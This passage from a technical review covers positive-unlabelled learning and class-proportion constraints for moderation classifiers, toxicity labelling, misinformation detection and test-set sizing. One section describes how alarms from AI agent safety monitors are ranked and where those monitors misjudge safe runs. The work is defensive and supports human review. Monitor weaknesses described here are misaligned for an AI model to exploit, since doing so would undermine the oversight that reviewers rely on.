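| Dist-PU | 81.6 | 87.1 | 73.5 | 72.6 |
| Count loss | 80.9 | – | 74.4 | – |
| CVIR | 85.5 | – | 78.5 | – |

On the first division, the correction moved Dist-PU from tenth place to first and uPU from thirteenth to sixth. It did not help Dist-PU on the second division, although Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Without the correction, methods designed for a fresh pool became less accurate as labelled positives increased, because β moved further from π.

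The results also weaken the case for count loss. Count loss beat nnPU on every task in Shukla and colleagues' own tests, but here corrected nnPU did better on both divisions of CIFAR-10 and both divisions of a second set of photographs. No method came first on every data set and measure, and some older, simpler methods did well.

Proxy accuracy is a poor guide for rare harms. The classifier from the first example, with 80% recall and 8% of messages flagged, has an accuracy of 95%. So does one that flags nothing. A better choice is the F1 score, which a developer can estimate from the same quantities:

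F1 = 2π × recall / (π + predicted positive rate).

This gives 62% for the useful classifier and 0% for the one that flags nothing. If reviewers can read only a fixed number of messages, the developer can compare recall at that number of flags, and this comparison does not require π.

### When the proportion is wrong

In Effland and Collins's test on English news text, F1 averaged 79.4 with a target of 30%, 87.1 with the true value of 23%, and 88.1 with 15%. Each average covers three random samples of 1,000 labelled names. The drop at 30% is clear, since all three scores were between 79.1 and 79.7. It is not clear that 15% is better than the true value, because it did slightly worse in one of the three samples.

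Setting the target too high does damage because the labels push the model's predicted rate up, and only the rate penalty counteracts them. With a target of 30%, the penalty pushes the model to keep predicting names after it has found all the real ones.

A target of 15% should also cause damage if the model actually meets it. For a model that flags a share t of items, the highest possible F1 score is

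2 × min(π, t) / (π + t).

With π at 23%, this limit is about 87% for t = 30% and 79% for t = 15%. It is approximate because the F1 score counts whole names. The model trained with the lower target scored 88.1%, so it almost certainly predicted more than 15%. The main experiment by Effland and Collins supports this explanation. The English model's predicted rate ended at 23%, close to the true share and above the permitted range of 10% to 20%, because the labelled names had raised it above a target that was too low.

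A target that is too low can still do harm. If the penalty has enough weight to hold the rate at the target, the labels can't raise it, and the model will miss positives, starting with the kinds that have the fewest labels. One type of error may also be more serious than the other. If the classifier on the platform with 500 harmful messages flags exactly the target share, a target that is too high by the ratio of 30% to 23% produces at least 150 false alarms, and one that is too low by the ratio of 15% to 23% produces at least 174 misses. The F1 score gives these errors about equal weight, but a platform that considers a miss ten times as serious as a false alarm would much prefer the high target.

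Errors of this size are likely when harm is rare. For a class at 0.5%, the same ratios give targets of 0.65% and 0.33%. The earlier stratified audit gave an interval of 0.37% to 0.77%, which includes the higher target and nearly reaches the lower one. A developer can train two models, with π set to opposite ends of the interval, and compare their recall on each kind of harm when both flag the same number of items. If the results are similar, a more precise estimate of π would add little.

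Mayhew and colleagues tested their round-by-round method with the same ratio for all languages. The true share of words in names ranged from 7.4% in Hindi to 16.6% in English. Averaged over eight languages, the F1 score was 62.4 with a ratio of 10%, 62.3 with 15% and 63.0 with the true ratios. Gains in some languages could have offset losses in others, but the method also tolerates some error. It uses the ratio to find unmarked words that may be names, then gives those words less weight in the final training. Mistakenly reducing the weight of a few true non-names does little harm because non-names are so common.

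Effland and Collins found that Mayhew and colleagues' code used the true ratio plus 5 percentage points, and that the extra 5 points were critical to competitive results. An overestimate helped this method, although it hurt the rate penalty on similar data. nnPU also did better with overestimates in Kiryo and colleagues' experiments. Because the effect of a wrong π differs between methods, a developer should test it on the method in use.

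The two papers also give different ratios for the same English collection, 16.6% and 23%, probably because Effland and Collins's model splits words into pieces, and unusual words such as names tend to split into more pieces. A proportion is correct only for the unit used to count it. The share of harmful messages on a platform is not the same as the share of harmful conversations, and neither is a suitable target for a model that classifies single sentences.

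### When prevalence changes after deployment

A classifier's precision can fall when harmful messages become rarer, even if the classifier and the types of harm stay the same. Suppose harassment drops from 5% of messages to 1%. The classifier from the first example still catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 4.2% of harmless ones. It now flags about 5% of all messages, and its precision has fallen from 50% to 16%.

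This calculation assumes *label shift*, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines as a change in prevalence that leaves the features of each class the same. Mielniczuk and colleagues note that most PU methods assume the class proportion is the same in the target data as in training.

Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, avoid this assumption by leaving the proportion out of training. Their model learns the ratio r(x) = f₊(x) / p(x), which measures how much more common a kind of item is among positives than in the whole pool. Training minimises

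average of r(x)²/2 over the unlabelled pool − average of r(x) over the labelled positives,

and neither term contains π. On the example platform with even labelling, messages with a slur make up 60% of the positives and 4% of the pool, so r = 15. For coded messages, r = 40% / 10% = 4. Multiplying by π gives the usual probabilities, 0.75 and 0.20.

The method then estimates two proportions, π for the training pool and π′ for the new one, from the same ratio that best bin estimation uses. The developer needs to keep only the trained model and a list of thresholds, so the method still works if privacy rules require the platform to delete the training messages. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the classifier flags an item when π r(x) exceeds

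π(1 − π′) / [(1 − π)π′ + π(1 − π′)].

With π = 5%, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.32 if prevalence doubles to 10%, and rises to 0.84 if prevalence drops to 1%. At 1%, the method no longer flags messages with a slur, because their score of 0.75 now corresponds to a 37% chance of being harmful. A version of the formula weights misses and false alarms differently. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm and prevalence is 10%, the threshold is 0.05, and the method also flags the coded messages.

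Nakajima and Sugiyama trained models on CIFAR-10 with a class proportion of 40% and tested them at four proportions. They compared their method with nnPU and with VPU, which also trains without π but does not adjust to the test data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Proportion in the test data | nnPU | VPU | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.3 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 84.4 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
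| 60% | 88.2 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| 80% | 92.3 | 82.9 | 92.5 |

The adjusted method had the best average on all four image data sets. It also beat nnPU by 4 points where the proportion had not changed, so the new threshold doesn't explain all of its advantage on CIFAR-10. Training does use one rough value related to π, a lower bound that limits overfitting. For handwritten digits, the researchers set this bound to 0.475, close to the true proportion of 0.5, so that experiment doesn't show how the method performs with a looser bound. None of the tests involved a rare class.

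Errors in the estimated proportion π are easier to repair if the developer uses π only after training, to set the threshold. They can then change the threshold without retraining, whereas a wrong π during nnPU training affects the whole model.

No threshold can compensate for a change in the harm itself. Suppose abusers send 300 more coded messages in place of 300 harmless ones that had neither a slur nor the phrase. True prevalence rises from 5% to 8%, but the estimate stays at 4% / 60% = 6.7% because it comes from messages with a slur, and their number has not changed. The estimate was already too high before the change because some messages with a slur are harmless. A new random audit would detect the increase.

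A rate penalty applies only during training, so a deployed model's average prediction can follow a change in prevalence, but only partly. If harassment doubles to 10% under label shift, a model with scores of 0.75 and 0.20 will predict an average of 7.5%. Retraining on the new messages with the old 5% target would push that average back down and remove half the positives the model should predict.

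### Signs, causes and checks

To test whether the predicted rate responds to harm, a developer can add held-out labelled positives to a sample of ordinary traffic until they make up 10% of the sample. A model with correct scores for the platform's three kinds of message gives the average positive a score of 0.53, so its average prediction should rise from 5% to about 9.8%. A model that predicts 5% for every message also satisfies the constraint, but its average will not change.

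The software around the model can also keep the share of flagged messages constant. A system that flags the top-scoring 5% of messages each day will flag the same share on a quiet day as during a coordinated attack.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunched near β for both blanks and held-out positives | The model meets the constraint with a constant prediction | Calculate proxy AUC, which will be close to 0.5 |
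| Labelled positives score near 1 in training but near β when held out | The model has memorised the labelled items | Compare recall on training and held-out positives |
| The total is right but recall is low on one kind of harm | Reviewers labelled that kind less often | Label a random sample from each group and calculate recall separately |
| The predicted rate never moves | The prediction is constant, or the system flags a fixed share | Add known positives to a sample, and look at scores before the threshold |
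| Estimated precision is above 100% | The labelled positives are unrepresentative, or π is too high | Estimate π again from a random sample, and review how items reached reviewers |
| Proxy AUC is high but the model flags almost everything or nothing | The threshold is wrong | Set it again using held-out positives |
| More flags turn out to be wrong while recall stays the same | Prevalence has fallen | Audit recent traffic and adjust the threshold |

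## Results on harmful text, misinformation and agent safety alarms

There is little direct evidence that a proportion constraint helps on safety data. Most of the experiments described so far used photographs, digits or news text. Four recent studies used safety data: toxic prompts, offensive memes and tweets, false news, and alarms about AI agents. Two of them held a rate near a target, and only the study of toxic prompts measured how much this helped.

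### False alarms from agent monitors

A cautious monitor flags many safe agent runs, and reviewers have to read each one before dismissing it. Yan and colleagues try to put the likely false alarms at the front of the queue, so their positive class is safe runs. They paired two collections of recorded agent runs, ATBench and TraceSafe, with three families of monitor to create four test settings. Each setting has 40 known-safe runs that the monitor passed, plus between 249 and 949 unlabelled alarms for training. The models then rank a separate set of target alarms. The four settings have 510 target alarms in total, of which 239 are false.

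Safe runs that the monitor passed may not represent the safe runs it flagged. Suppose a monitor flags every run in which an agent deletes files. Some deletions are harmful, and others are what the user asked for. The passed runs contain no deletions, so a classifier can separate them perfectly from the alarms by looking for deletions. It then gives every alarm a low score and learns nothing about which deletions the user wanted. This is Case 4 of the earlier example, since a safe run that raised an alarm has no chance of getting a label.

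The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC, out of 100), averaged over the four settings. It also gives the number of false alarms among the first 27, 52 and 104 alarms in the queue (about 5%, 10% and 20% of the total). The random-order figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Order of review | AUPRC | First 27 | First 52 | First 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 50 | 12.6 | 24.4 | 48.9 |
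| Monitor's own score | 53.4 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| nnPU | 53.4 | 12.7 | 24.7 | 52.3 |
| Dist-PU | 57.8 | 16.0 | 29.3 | 54.3 |
| Language model as judge | 57.8 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA | 59.2 | 17.0 | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 64.4 | 22.7 | 37.0 | 65.0 |

nnPU, which reweights the loss, found no more false alarms in the first 27 alarms than a random order would. Dist-PU and PULDA, which hold the average score near a target, did better. But a one-class model trained only on the 40 safe runs, without the training alarms, scored 57.7, about the same as Dist-PU. Modelling the uneven labelling did not help much either. Bekker and Davis's algorithm, which learns both the classifier and the labelling propensity, scored 54.1, probably because reweighting cannot correct for a propensity of zero.

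The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which assessed each run separately and was given no examples. It is a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so its score is weak evidence of how well a current model could do.

#### How the method works

The method first moves the safe examples closer to the alarms. A helper classifier learns to distinguish passed runs from flagged ones. Its boundary approximates the monitor's decision, not the true division between safe and unsafe. For each safe example, the program finds the nearest point on that boundary, leaving the features that describe the task unchanged. It then uses the score

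(1 − λ) × f(original example) + λ × f(moved example),

where f is the model's safety score. The weight λ is larger when the example is already close to the boundary, so the program relies less on examples that it would have to move a long way.

Training then pushes the alarms' scores below those of the safe examples. This would bury the false alarms along with the real ones, so each alarm gets a protection weight q between 0 and 1, and the loss is

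sum of (1 − q) × (loss for that alarm) / sum of (1 − q).

An alarm with a weight of 0.6 gets only 40% of the usual push. The weights depend on the model's current scores and on how close each alarm is to the helper classifier's boundary. The weights in each pool of alarms must add up to a fixed total, called the *protection mass*. A protected alarm remains unlabelled, and the model can still rank it low.

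Models with different random starting points can rank the same alarms quite differently. The program therefore trains three models, takes each alarm's median rank, and trains a final model both to fit the data and to reproduce the median ranking. A second stage adjusts the ranking using similarities between runs.

#### A proportion far below the truth

The method's loss includes a proportion constraint, which keeps the average safety score of the alarms near an estimated share of false alarms. The constraint uses a running average, as PULDA does. The protection mass is this estimated share multiplied by the number of alarms, rounded up. In all four settings, the estimate is far below the true share of false alarms.

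| Data and monitor | Target alarms | False alarms | True share | Estimated share | Eight times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, AgentDoG | 56 | 30 | 54% | 2.4% | 19% |
| ATBench, Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 58% | 2.4% | 19% |
| TraceSafe, AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45% | 1.0% | 8% |
| TraceSafe, StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39% | 1.3% | 10% |

Much like best bin estimation, the estimate is based on the share of alarms that look very similar to the safe examples, divided by the share of safe examples that do. This ratio could not fall below the true proportion under SCAR, but it can here because the monitor has already passed most of the safe runs that look typical. Yan and colleagues describe the figure as the amount of safe behaviour among the alarms that the labelled examples support, and do not claim that it estimates the true share.

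The researchers also tried 0.5, 2, 4 and 8 times the estimate. AUPRC stayed between 61.5 and 64.4, and the number of false alarms in the first 27 stayed between 21.7 and 22.7. They do not explain why the results changed so little, but two features of the design may explain it.

The first reason is that the push on alarms changes only slightly across the range. By the published formula, when 239 alarms are false, the total protection mass for the target alarms rises from 5 to 60, so the average push on an alarm falls only from 99% of full strength to 88%. The second is that AUPRC depends only on the order of the alarms, which a model can keep while meeting a different target, as shown earlier. Results for nnPU and Dist-PU, which have no protection mass, also varied by at most slightly more than a point.

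The original estimate gave the best result, and eight times that estimate gave the worst, even though it is closer to the true value. The 2.9-point drop is probably not just due to random starting points, since the standard deviation over three runs was 0.2 at the original setting. The drop may have occurred because a larger mass also protects more of the genuine alarms.

These tests don't show how any of the methods would perform with the correct proportion, because Dist-PU, PULDA and nnPU all used the same low estimates. The true share was 22 to 45 times the estimate. A developer could get a much better estimate, within about 10 percentage points, by reading 100 random alarms. This would also provide examples of unsafe runs, so the developer could then use ordinary supervised training with both classes.

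The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the constraint, because Yan and colleagues did not test a version without it. The basic model, which already includes the constraint, scored 58.4, between Dist-PU and PULDA. Moving the safe examples and protecting alarms raised the score to 60.4, learning from the three models' order raised it to 61.9, and the second stage raised it to 64.4. The full method scored 59.3 with 10 safe examples and 66.5 with 80.

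#### A larger test

The advantage over PULDA in the first 27 alarms is fewer than six alarms, so the larger test is more informative. The larger test used 600 of the 2,000 test cases in Agent-SafetyBench for training and the other 1,400 for evaluation. Two monitors raised 4,054 alarms on the evaluation cases, of which 638 (16%) were false, a much smaller share than in the first test.

PULDA had an AUPRC of 24.4, and the new method had 28.7. Resampling the cases gave a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.6 points for the difference. The first 5% of the queue, about 203 alarms, contained 94 false alarms when ordered by the new method, 66 when ordered by PULDA and 34 when ordered by the monitors' own scores. It would contain about 32 in a random order.

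More than half of the false alarms concerned unsafe information or misinformation. In that category, the new method scored 69.9, compared with 63.3 for the monitors' own scores and 59.1 for PULDA. For harmful or vulnerable code, where only 62 of 716 alarms were false, the new method scored 29.4 and PULDA 27.7.

The method ranks alarms for review but does not determine whether a run is safe. A platform that automatically dismissed the first 203 alarms in the larger queue would have ignored 109 unsafe runs. Even in the first test, where the ranking was more accurate, about 4 of the first 27 alarms were genuine. Yan and colleagues leave the monitor's decisions in force and recommend keeping reviewers involved.

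### Toxicity from one label per item

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, trained classifiers on 88,762 prompts and chatbot responses. Experts labelled each training item with only its most salient category, chosen from 14 categories of harm, such as fraud, malware and privacy violations, and one for harmless text. For the validation and test items, ten people marked every category that applied, and a majority vote decided the final labels.

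The paper reports 24,034 labels on 15,063 fully labelled items, or 1.6 per item, although the data set sizes it gives add up to only 10,000. If the training items are similar, giving each one a single label omits more than a third of the true labels. The experts chose the most salient category, so the labels are not missing at random. If fraud usually appears alongside a more obvious crime, few of the prompts that involve fraud will be labelled as fraud.

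Kou and colleagues apply a proportion constraint for each category to the labels rather than the model's predictions. They first score every training item for every category and adjust the scores so that similar items have similar scores. They then measure how common each category is in the validation set and label the same share of training items positive, starting with the highest scores, and the rest negative. For example, if 12% of the validation prompts violated privacy, the top 12% of the 48,768 training prompts in the largest data set, or 5,852, would be labelled positive for that category.

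The table gives the mean average precision over the categories, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the parts of the method are added one at a time.

| Version | First set of prompts | Second set of prompts | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.437 | 0.155 | 0.280 |
| With scores from similar items | 0.463 | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| With category proportions as well | 0.483 | 0.191 | 0.291 |
| With links between categories as well | 0.503 | 0.206 | 0.306 |

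Using the known class proportions improved precision on all three data sets, by 0.020, 0.013 and 0.004. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. On the responses, however, the share of category pairs in the wrong order fell from 14.5% to 11.3%, a larger improvement than the precision figure would lead one to expect.

This is the most direct evidence for using known proportions on harmful text, but it has several weaknesses. The proportions came from 1,000 or 2,000 fully labelled items per data set. A developer could also train on those items, and the paper does not compare the two uses. The published rule can also overturn a human label. If an expert marked a prompt as malware but its score is not among the highest for that category, the rule relabels the prompt as negative. Mayhew and colleagues' rule for keeping annotated names prevents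 most such losses.

The proportions also depend on what the annotators recognised. All 16 were men from the same country, and most were not native speakers of English. The paper argues that gender is unlikely to have affected the labels. But if they all tended to miss a type of harassment, the validation set would understate its frequency, and the rule would carry that error into the training labels.

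Kou and colleagues also offer a proof that training on estimated labels carries no more risk than treating blanks as negatives. The proof assumes that the estimated labels are at least as reliable as those blanks, which a developer would need to check. They also infer a lower risk from a smaller bound on the number of examples required, which does not follow because the bound is only an upper limit.

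The trained classifier had an average precision of 0.50 on the first set of prompts, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o, which had no training on the task. The comparison favours the classifier because average precision rewards a detailed ranking, which the language models could not provide once the researchers had converted their answers to yes or no for each category.

### Offensive content with 100 labels

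Semi-supervised learning also uses unlabelled text, but it starts with labelled examples of both classes. Many methods make an altered copy of each unlabelled text and train the classifier to give both versions the same answer. For a safety classifier, the alteration must not change whether the text is harmful. Replacing words with synonyms could turn "kill the process" into "murder the process", so alterations designed for safety data are better than general-purpose ones.

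Self-training is another semi-supervised approach, in which the classifier labels some of the unlabelled data and then learns from those labels. *Multi-Agent VLMs Guided Self-Training with PNU Loss for Low-Resource Offensive Content Detection* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests it on hateful memes, misogynous memes and offensive tweets, with 100 labelled items in each training set. In each round, a large vision-language model judges the 500 items that the classifier labelled most confidently, once as a strict moderator and once as a user who values free expression. In each role, the model receives the other role's reasoning before it gives a final answer.

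If both roles agree with the classifier, the item gets a soft label: a target of 0.67 for offensive or 0.33 for harmless. Items on which they disagree stay unlabelled. The training loss combines an ordinary supervised part with a PU part based on nnPU:

(1 − γ) × supervised loss + γ × PU loss.

This loss does not keep the predicted positive rate near a target. It uses the class proportion only as a weight, which the researchers fixed at 0.5. They report that other values biased the model towards one class and reduced performance. The misogyny and tweet data are balanced, so a weight of 0.5 matches their class proportion, but only about 30% of the hateful-meme data are positive.

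| Training | Hateful memes | Misogynous memes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels only | 59.2 | 62.2 | 85.3 |
| Self-training, classifier alone | 70.0 | 67.0 | 86.5 |
| Self-training with the large model's checks | 72.7 | 73.5 | 86.7 |

The figures are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. On the misogynous memes, adding the PU part with γ = 0.1 raised the score from 68.8 to 73.5. On the hateful memes, the score fell from 72.7 to 71.5 when it was added. The wrong class proportion may have contributed, but Wang, Ji and colleagues suggest a different reason. Collectors often find offensive content by searching for offensive words, they argue, so even the harmless items contain such cues and the agreed labels lean towards "offensive". They argue that this skew is greater in the balanced data sets, where the PU part is more useful.

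The method also needs more labels than the headline figure, because after each round the program keeps the new labels only if the classifier improves on a development set of about 900 to 1,000 labelled items. The large model on its own was more accurate than the classifier it helped to train, scoring 74.6 on the hateful memes and 81.6 on the misogynous ones, so the main benefit of the method is a small classifier that costs much less to run.

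### Misinformation and manipulated images

*Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses PU learning more narrowly. Every article in the data is labelled real or fake, but labels are missing for whether the images or videos were manipulated and whether the purpose was harmless. An existing detector found manipulated images in 66.4% of the fake articles in the Twitter data and 10.0% of the real ones, so this information could help to identify false news.

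The researchers train one classifier to detect manipulated images and another to judge whether the manipulation is harmful. For the first, they make labelled positives by copying the articles' images and pasting one part of each copy over another part, and they treat the original images as unlabelled. For the second, the positive class is harmless manipulation. They assume that any manipulation in a real article is harmless, such as a watermark, so they use manipulated images from real articles as positives and treat those from fake articles as unlabelled.

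Both classifiers use a loss that needs no class proportion:

log(average of f over the unlabelled images) − average of log f over the labelled positives,

where f is the predicted probability. Halving every prediction lowers both terms by log 2 and leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore teach the model which images are more likely to be positive, but not what share of them are. The manipulation classifier also learns from 12,614 fully labelled images, which help to set the level of its scores. The purpose classifier has no such examples, so a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean an even chance that the manipulation was harmless.

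The method relies on SCAR, and there is reason to doubt it for both questions. The researchers made all the labelled manipulations by copying and pasting within an image, whereas real ones also include splicing and colour changes. In one of their examples, the model correctly classified an image with altered colours as manipulated, but with a low confidence score. Harmless edits in real articles may also differ from harmless edits in fake ones.

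Removing the PU loss for manipulation lowered macro-F1 by about 0.3 points on each of three data sets, from 80.0 to 79.7 on celebrity news, from 91.7 to 91.4 on Chinese social media posts, and from 80.6 to 80.3 on short videos. The full method's scores had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.8 points across runs, so these differences could be due to chance. Removing both the purpose classifier's loss and the loss that passes the manipulation detector's knowledge to the main model lowered macro-F1 by 1.3 to 1.7 points, but this comparison does not show how much each loss contributed.

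Wang, Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that applies PU learning to the articles themselves, with some verified real articles as labelled positives and all the others unlabelled. A proportion constraint would suit that task better, since a platform could estimate the share of real articles from a random audit. But if fact-checkers mostly choose widely shared or disputed stories, the verified articles will not represent ordinary reporting, and knowing the correct overall share will not remove that bias.

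## How much human labelling can be saved

A proportion constraint can reduce the number of labels needed to train a classifier, but not the number needed to test the finished classifier. For rare harms, testing often takes more labels than training.

### Skimming compared with exhaustive annotation

In 2021, Effland and Collins compared two ways of marking names in text. An exhaustive annotator marks every name in each document, while a skimming annotator marks only the first few and so covers more documents with the same number of labels. The experiments used pretrained networks from around 2019, so the differences between methods are now more informative than the scores.

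To simulate skimming, a program opened a random document, read from the top, marked each name with a probability of 80%, and moved on after 10 names. It stopped at 1,000 names, which left between 0.8% and 8.5% of the original labels in seven data sets. The labels are biased because names near the top of a document are much more likely to be labelled. The table compares this simulation with the earlier one, which simulated annotators who don't speak the language and kept the labels on half the names.

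| Training method | F1 with 1,000 skimmed names | F1 with half the names marked |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged words as non-names | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| The same, with shifted scores | 66.9 | 75.4 |
| Mayhew and colleagues' method | 59.0 | 74.8 |
| A random sample of untagged phrases as non-names | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| Rate penalty | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| All labels | 85.6 | 85.6 |

With half the names marked, the penalty was barely better than subtracting a constant from every "not a name" score. But choosing the constant required a labelled validation set, on which the researchers tried 30 values for each data set. With 1,000 names marked, the penalty had a clearer advantage, but it still scored about 14 points below full labelling.

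Its lead over the next-best method is small. Effland and Collins give it as 2.3 points, but the averages they report differ by 2.1. None of the models trained well on the Arabic data, and without that data set the lead is 1.4 points. The two methods also used different rules for discarding unannotated text. When both discarded everything after the last annotated name in each document, the scores were 70.3 and 69.6, and the difference was not statistically significant.

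Discarding text helped much more with the simplest method, which treats untagged words as non-names. Its F1 score rose from 1.7 on the full text to 65.0 on the trimmed text. A platform that records where each reviewer stopped reading an agent log can make the same improvement without extra labelling.

Skimming made annotators only 3% faster on average. Four researchers each spent 20 minutes skimming and 20 minutes annotating exhaustively. They marked 91, 90, 109 and 179 names when skimming, and 83, 85, 117 and 170 when annotating exhaustively, so the third researcher was slower when skimming. Any saving therefore has to come from the wider range of documents that skimming covers.

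Effland and Collins measured that saving on English news text, with three random samples at each size.

| Names marked | Share of all names | Better combination | Lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | Exhaustive, ordinary training | Scores varied widely |
| 500 | 2.1% | Skimming, rate penalty | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | Skimming, rate penalty | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.3% | Equal, at 90.8 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | Exhaustive, ordinary training | 0.5 |

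Skimming with the penalty scored about 87.9 with 1,000 names, and its lead puts exhaustive annotation at about 86.4. Exhaustive annotation reached 90.8 with 5,000 names. If its score rises evenly with the logarithm of the number of labels, a rough interpolation suggests it would need about 1,700 names to match skimming with 1,000. The saving is about 40% at this size and disappears by 5,000 names.

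The training method also has to suit the labels. Ordinary training worked better than training with the penalty on exhaustively annotated documents, because the unmarked words really were non-names. Effland and Collins suggest skimming at first and switching to exhaustive annotation later. Their loss can use confirmed non-names, so a developer could train on skimmed and exhaustively annotated documents together.

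In this experiment's English data, 23% of words belong to names, so annotators spend much of their time marking them. In moderation, if 0.5% of messages are harmful, reviewers spend nearly all their time reading harmless ones. Recording "harmless" after reading a short message takes almost no extra work, so leaving the label blank saves almost nothing. Partial labelling saves more on long agent logs, where an expert can stop at the first violation, and on items that reviewers would otherwise check against many categories.

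### One label per image

Cole and colleagues tested the many-category case by taking four fully labelled image collections and keeping one positive label per image, chosen at random from those that applied. The table gives mean average precision for a linear classifier on fixed image features. The method with a constraint is the version that also estimates the missing labels.

| Data set | Categories | Share of positives labelled | Blanks as negatives | With constraint | All labels |
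|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC12 | 20 | 67% | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| NUS | 81 | 53% | 46.2 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| COCO | 80 | 34% | 62.3 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| CUB | 312 | 3% | 17.2 | 16.2 | 29.1 |

The gap between the constrained method and full labelling grows as the share of labelled positives falls. VOC12 images have only 1.5 positive categories on average, so a single label captures most of them. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, has about 31 positive attributes per image, and there the constrained method did worse than treating missing labels as negatives.

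Cole and colleagues describe the VOC12 result as comparable performance with 20 times fewer labels, since full labelling needs 20 answers per image. That count leaves out the validation set. The researchers kept all the labels on a fifth of the training images and used them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Those 1,143 images have about 22,900 labels, while the images used for training have about 4,600. The total is about 27,400, compared with 114,340 for labelling the whole collection fully, so the saving is about fourfold.

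Estimating the proportion took few labels. With five fully labelled VOC12 images, estimates of the average number of positive labels per image usually fell between 1.0 and 2.0, and performance was stable across that range.

Much of the improvement was also possible without knowing the class proportion. *Label smoothing* trains the model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, which reduces the damage from wrong labels. Combined with treating missing labels as negatives, it scored 85.3 on VOC12 and 64.8 on COCO. When the researchers first trained only the last layer and then the whole network, label smoothing scored 69.2 on COCO and the constrained method scored 69.0.

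The random choice of label favours all these methods. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators may prefer familiar categories or prominent objects. The experts who gave each toxic prompt only its most salient category chose this way, so a platform that labels as they did should expect a smaller saving.

### Topaz

The largest reported saving comes from microscopy, where working out a protein's structure often takes more than 100,000 particle images and picking them out by hand can take months. Bepler and colleagues trained Topaz on 1,000 labelled particles from each of three data sets and compared its picks with particle sets that researchers had already curated.

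| Protein | Particles found, relative to the curated set | Change in resolution |
|---|---|---|
| T20S proteasome | 3.22 times | About 0.15 Å finer |
| 80S ribosome | 1.72 times | About 0.05 Å finer |
| Aldolase | 3.68 times | None |

The researchers checked the extra particles by rebuilding the structures without any particles from the curated sets, and got nearly identical results. In separate tests on two other data sets, both of Topaz's rate penalties clearly outperformed nnPU and treating unlabelled examples as negatives. The labels in those tests were random samples of the known particles, so the SCAR assumption held.

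Other laboratories have used Topaz with similarly few labels. In *Near-atomic structure of the inner ring*, a study of a large protein complex in yeast, researchers picked 1,731 particles by hand, and Topaz then found 279,900.

A safety classifier has a harder task than a particle picker. The particles in a sample are copies of the same protein, so missing some of them matters little, and averaging over many images reduces the effect of wrong picks. Bepler and colleagues could also set the score threshold by checking which set of particles gave the sharpest structure, but a moderation team has no comparable measurement that works without labels. A later comparison, *Accurate cryo-EM protein particle picking*, reports an average recall of 80% and a precision of 70% for Topaz. Those figures can be good enough for reconstructing a protein, but a platform screening for credible threats could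 not accept missing a fifth of them.

### The size of the test set

Suppose a platform wants to show that its classifier catches more than 99% of harmful messages. If the true recall were exactly 99%, the chance of catching all of n random harmful messages would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so reviewers need about 300 harmful messages, and the classifier must catch every one. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, reviewers would have to label about 60,000 random messages to find that many.

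| Recall to show, with 95% confidence | Harmful messages needed, with no miss | Messages to read at 0.5% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 5,800 | 580 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 11,800 | 1,180 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 59,800 | 5,980 |

The classifier also has to be considerably better than the target to be likely to pass. One with a true recall of 99.5% has a 22% chance of catching all 299 harmful messages. Allowing one miss gives a good classifier a better chance, but the test then requires 473 harmful messages, which take about 95,000 readings to find.

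Training with a proportion constraint does not change these numbers, because they depend on prevalence and the claim being tested. Testing on held-out labelled positives requires fewer labels, but uneven labelling can bias the result.

#### Sampling by score

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling by classifier score, the method described earlier for estimating π, to reduce the human labelling needed to report recall. In the following example, a hypothetical platform has a million messages and a classifier whose true recall is 90%.

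| Group | Messages | Harmful | Messages read | Harmful messages expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 225 |
| Not flagged, higher scores | 80,000 | 450 | 5,000 | 28 |
| Not flagged, lowest scores | 900,000 | 50 | 4,000 | 0.2 |

The developer scales each count up to the size of its group, then divides the estimated number of flagged harmful messages by the estimated total number of harmful messages. With these 10,000 readings, the standard error of recall is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for 10,000 random messages. A simple random sample would need about 29,000 readings to reach the same standard error.

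The saving depends on how the readings are divided. As *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) sets out for estimates of accuracy, the variance is

V = Σ Wₖ² Vₖ,

where Wₖ is a group's share of all items and Vₖ is the variance of the estimate within that group. A group with 90% of the messages therefore has a large effect even when it contains very little harm. In the example, reviewers will find nothing harmful in the lowest-scoring group about 80% of the time. If they do find one message, it stands for 225, and the estimated recall falls from about 91% to 87%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) also notes that an estimate of recall calculated this way is biased, because it is a ratio of estimates.

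A standard error can also make the test look more conclusive than it is. Finding no harmful messages among 4,000 of the lowest-scoring ones is consistent with as many as 675 in the whole lowest-scoring group, which would mean a true recall as low as 80%.

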